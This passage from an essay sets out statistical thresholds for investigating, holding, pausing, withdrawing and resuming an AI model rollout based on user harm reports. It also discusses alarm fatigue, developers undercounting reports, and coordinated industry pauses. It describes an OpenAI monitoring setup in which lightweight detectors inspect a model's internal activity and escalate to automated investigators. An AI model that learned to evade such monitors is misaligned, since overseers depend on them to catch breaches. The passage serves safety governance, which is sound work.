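The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance equally among the categories. With 0.125% per category, the total stays below 2.5%, but the flat rule's first threshold rises from 19 reports to 23. The chance of catching a doubling at the first look then drops from 62% to 28%. Equal shares also set the same standard for a rise in fatal poisoning advice as for a rise in rude answers. A team could reserve most of the allowance for the few categories that involve serious harm to people, and track the other categories without pausing the release over them.

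Another option is to combine the categories. Silva and Kulldorff's software can weight outcomes by severity when it compares two groups, such as users of the new model and a holdback. If a death has a weight of 10 and a minor injury a weight of 1, two extra deaths count as much as 20 extra minor injuries. The combined test has one false-alarm allowance instead of 20, and it can detect a broad rise that is too small to show in any single category. But a large fall in minor injuries could offset those two deaths and hide them, so the most severe harms still need their own bounds.

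The team can also accept a 40% chance of a false alarm if an alarm triggers an afternoon's investigation instead of a pause. A 40% chance of pausing a safe model is intolerable.

### Alarm fatigue

When alerts trigger too easily, people stop reading them. If the team investigates any category that reaches 15 reports at the first look, a safe category has an 8% chance of triggering an alert, so 20 safe categories would produce one or two false alerts on average. If the true rate of reports has doubled in one category in 100, about one alert in ten is genuine, the same proportion as in the Vaccine Safety Datalink's first three years.

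A threshold of 15 reports catches 90% of doublings at the first look if staff read every alert, but only 45% if tired staff dismiss half of the alerts unread. A threshold of 19 catches 62% if staff take its alerts seriously, which is more than the lower threshold catches when half its alerts are ignored. Lowering the threshold helps only as long as the team has enough people to check the alerts.

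Automatic triage can help those people handle more cases. The system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts with detectors that need little computing and inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams only for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The same approach could work for user reports, with software merging duplicates and people reading the rest.

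Staff should also record what each alert turned out to be. If one source produces 50 false alerts in a row, they can tighten that source's threshold and leave the others alone. They should check a random sample of cases that raised no alert too, or they will learn about false alarms but not about missed harms.

### Pressure on the count

A rule that pauses a release at 19 reports gives the developer a reason to keep the count below 19. Staff can decide that a report is not serious, merge two incidents into one, or move the reporting button to a less visible page. They may undercount without being dishonest, because many reports are ambiguous and a team that has worked on a model for a year will tend to interpret them in the model's favor.

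Lenient review of reports can make a pause much less likely. A model that doubles the rate of reports produces 20 on average by the first look. If reviewers reclassify a quarter of them as minor, an average of 15 remain, and the chance that the flat rule triggers a pause falls from 62% to 18%.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, raise the same worry about tests for dangerous capabilities. Without an independent tester, developers may, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

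The developer can mix reports about both models, remove the labels and have the same people grade them all, so that reviewers can't favour the new model. If they dismiss a quarter of the reports about each model, the comparison stays fair but rests on less data. An outside evaluator can then grade a random sample of the dismissed reports. The developer should also apply any change in the definition of serious harm to the old model's reports before comparing the models.

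People can also inflate the count on purpose. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. If the rule is public and anyone can file a report, a rival or an organised group of critics could inflate the count to trigger a pause. The team should verify reports before counting them towards a pause, which is another reason to have a step before the pause.

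### A graded rule

So far each rule has had one threshold and one response. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can respond in many other ways. It can block particular users, limit how much anyone can use the model, filter some answers, switch off a tool such as web browsing, forbid a high-risk use, or reserve access for a list of trusted customers. Safety researchers call such measures deployment corrections, and a full shutdown is the most drastic. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real AI incidents, likewise separates pauses and limits on use from market withdrawal.

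The table applies this idea to a single category of harm at the first look, with 10 reports expected. The last column gives the probability of a doubling when the count is exactly at the threshold, assuming a 1% prior.

| Reports | Response | Safe models that reach it | Doubled models that reach it | Probability that harm has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Investigate | 8% | 90% | 1.5% |
| 17 | Hold expansion | 2.7% | 78% | 6% |
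| 19 | Pause | 0.7% | 62% | 19% |
| 28 | Withdraw | 0.0002% | 5% | 99% |

At 17 reports, the team keeps the model at its current share of users and investigates what caused the reports. Under the earlier 20-to-1 rule, the team would have paused at 17, but that rule had no milder step.

These thresholds rise as data accumulate. At the second look, a hold would start at 30 reports, a pause at 33 and withdrawal at 43. The rule would put about 7% of safe releases on hold at some point during the rollout. That rate would be high for a pause, but during a hold of a few days, people who already have the model keep their access.

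Withdrawal requires the strongest evidence because it is the hardest step to undo. Even 28 reports should not lead to it automatically. They show that harm has risen, but the cause may be one faulty tool that the developer can repair. Withdrawal makes sense if the harm is real and serious and the developer cannot fix its cause.

The team should be able to skip steps on this ladder. A credible report of working instructions for a pathogen should still trigger an immediate pause. Harm that spreads within minutes needs an automatic response, since no committee can meet that fast. For harms nobody anticipated, people need the authority to act without a threshold. Any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line, and a developer could give the same power to whoever is on duty, including overnight.

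Each step is easier to take if the developer has prepared for it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it. A model used by thousands of businesses is harder to switch off, and if a hospital relies on it, a sudden pause could injure someone. The developer should agree on a fallback with such customers before release, such as the previous model or a human operator. It should also exempt safety pauses from any uptime guarantee in its contracts, because penalties for pausing would give it a reason to demand stronger evidence before it paused.

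### When to resume

A pause also needs a rule for ending it. There are three good reasons to resume. The team may find that the reports were mistaken, it may repair the model, or it may decide that the harm is real but acceptable given the model's benefits. US authorities resumed Johnson & Johnson vaccinations for the third reason. Each reason calls for different evidence, so a developer should state which one it is relying on.

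Alaga and Schuett's five-step scheme includes a condition for resuming work. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model passes a safety threshold.

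They suggest setting this safety threshold higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. They don't say where either threshold should lie, and they expect that whoever decides will need some discretion.

To measure the gap between the two in the example rollout, suppose the flat rule has paused the model at 19 reports, which puts the probability of a doubling at 19%. An investigation finds no mistakes in the reports but can't identify their cause. The team resumes at 1% of users, with the model unchanged, and checks the evidence again after another batch.

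If the new batch brings 12 reports, the probability falls to 4.3%. That is just below 4.8%, the level at which a team with a 20-to-1 cost ratio would pause, but a 13th report would have put it at 8%. A team that used one threshold for both decisions could therefore pause and resume every few days. If the batch brings 10 reports, the probability returns to about 1%, its level before release.

A safe model has a 79% chance of producing 12 reports or fewer, but only a 58% chance of producing 10 or fewer. For a doubled model, the chances are 4% and 1%. Lowering the limit from 12 to 10 would keep out three more of every hundred doubled models, but it would also make 21 more of every hundred safe models wait for another batch. The extra batch also puts users at risk. If the probability of a doubling is 19%, it leads to about two additional reports of serious harm on average, so the team should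 first run every useful test that involves no users.

When the team resumes, the 19 original reports must still count unless there has been a real change to the model or its safeguards. If the count restarted from zero without such a change, a model that doubles the rate of harm would have a 38% chance of passing the first look. Over three such restarts, its chance of passing at least once would be 76%.

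Developers tend to test a repaired model on the failures they already know. If a developer replays 20 past failures and the new safeguards catch all of them, the safeguards could still miss up to 14% of similar failures, by the usual 95% limit, and far more of any new kind. OpenAI's replay before it restored access to its long-horizon model has this weakness, although the weeks of limited use that followed added some evidence.

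### No published number for resuming

Developers have written much more about when to stop than about when to start again. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared frontier developers' safety policies and found that they typically define the model abilities that should halt a release. It also noted no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, the phrase developers often use to define when a halt ends.

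OpenAI's framework has the same gap. Its halt at the Critical level ends once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This condition is nearly circular because the framework gives no way to measure whether safeguards meet that standard.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided on each remaining kind of work separately. This order is sensible because low-risk work doesn't have to wait for the hardest case. The company listed its new requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but gave no maximum failure rate for the new systems. Anthropic has been no more specific. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next models, but the quoted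 passage doesn't define that standard.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before they cross agreed capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how to pass it.

Some vagueness in a rule for resuming is reasonable, because nobody can write a test in advance for a failure nobody has imagined. A fixed number could also force a developer to resume when its staff still have good reasons to worry. But for a harm the team already counts, such as the reports in the rollout, it can choose a threshold before the release. The team can require that threshold to be met before resuming, and still stay paused afterward if it has other reasons to worry.

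A rule for resuming matters more when the bar for pausing is low. A low bar produces many pauses of safe models, and the argument for it assumes that those pauses are short. If nobody knows what would end a pause, it can drag on because the team has no standard for showing that a safe model is safe. If false pauses last ten times as long as planned, C becomes ten times as large, while L barely changes because a team that continued would have looked again after the next batch anyway. The ratio of L to C then falls from 20 to 2, and the threshold for a reversible pause at the first look rises from 17 reports to 21. After one or two such pauses, the developer will probably raise the bar or stop using the rule.

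The vague standard can also let the developer resume too early. If customers complain and a rival launches a new model, the developer can simply declare the problem solved. If the model was harmful, the pause has only delayed the damage by a week or two. Outsiders can't object that the developer broke its rule for resuming, because it never had one. The low bar for pausing then looks cautious, even though harmful models return as easily as safe ones.

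A developer can guard against both failures by publishing what evidence it needs to resume, who will review it and by what date. If the evidence is still missing on that date, the reviewer should have to extend the pause for a stated reason, restrict the model or withdraw it, rather than let the release resume by default.

### Pausing together

A developer faces more pressure to end a pause early if a rival gains customers during it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is meant to remove that pressure by having other developers pause similar work at the same time. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the question did not cover its competitors.

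Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that requires pauses. They consider the shared auditor especially promising. It would run the same tests on everyone's models, tell the other developers when a model fails, and decide when work may resume. A direct agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law, and voluntary pauses have no enforcement. Alaga and Schuett concede that developers may hesitate to give one auditor so much power.

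False alarms become more frequent and more costly when developers coordinate their pauses. If five developers each have a 2.5% chance of a false pause per release, and all of them stop whenever one does, a round of five releases has a 12% chance of at least one industry-wide false pause. Each would cost about five times as much as a single company's pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high danger threshold for their scheme, but warn that it must not be so high that it misses dangerous models.

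The 19 reports that justify pausing one model in the rollout would therefore be far too weak a reason to stop a whole industry, but they would still be worth sharing. Another developer that trained its model in a similar way can check its own data for the same harm within a day, and delay its next expansion until the check is done.
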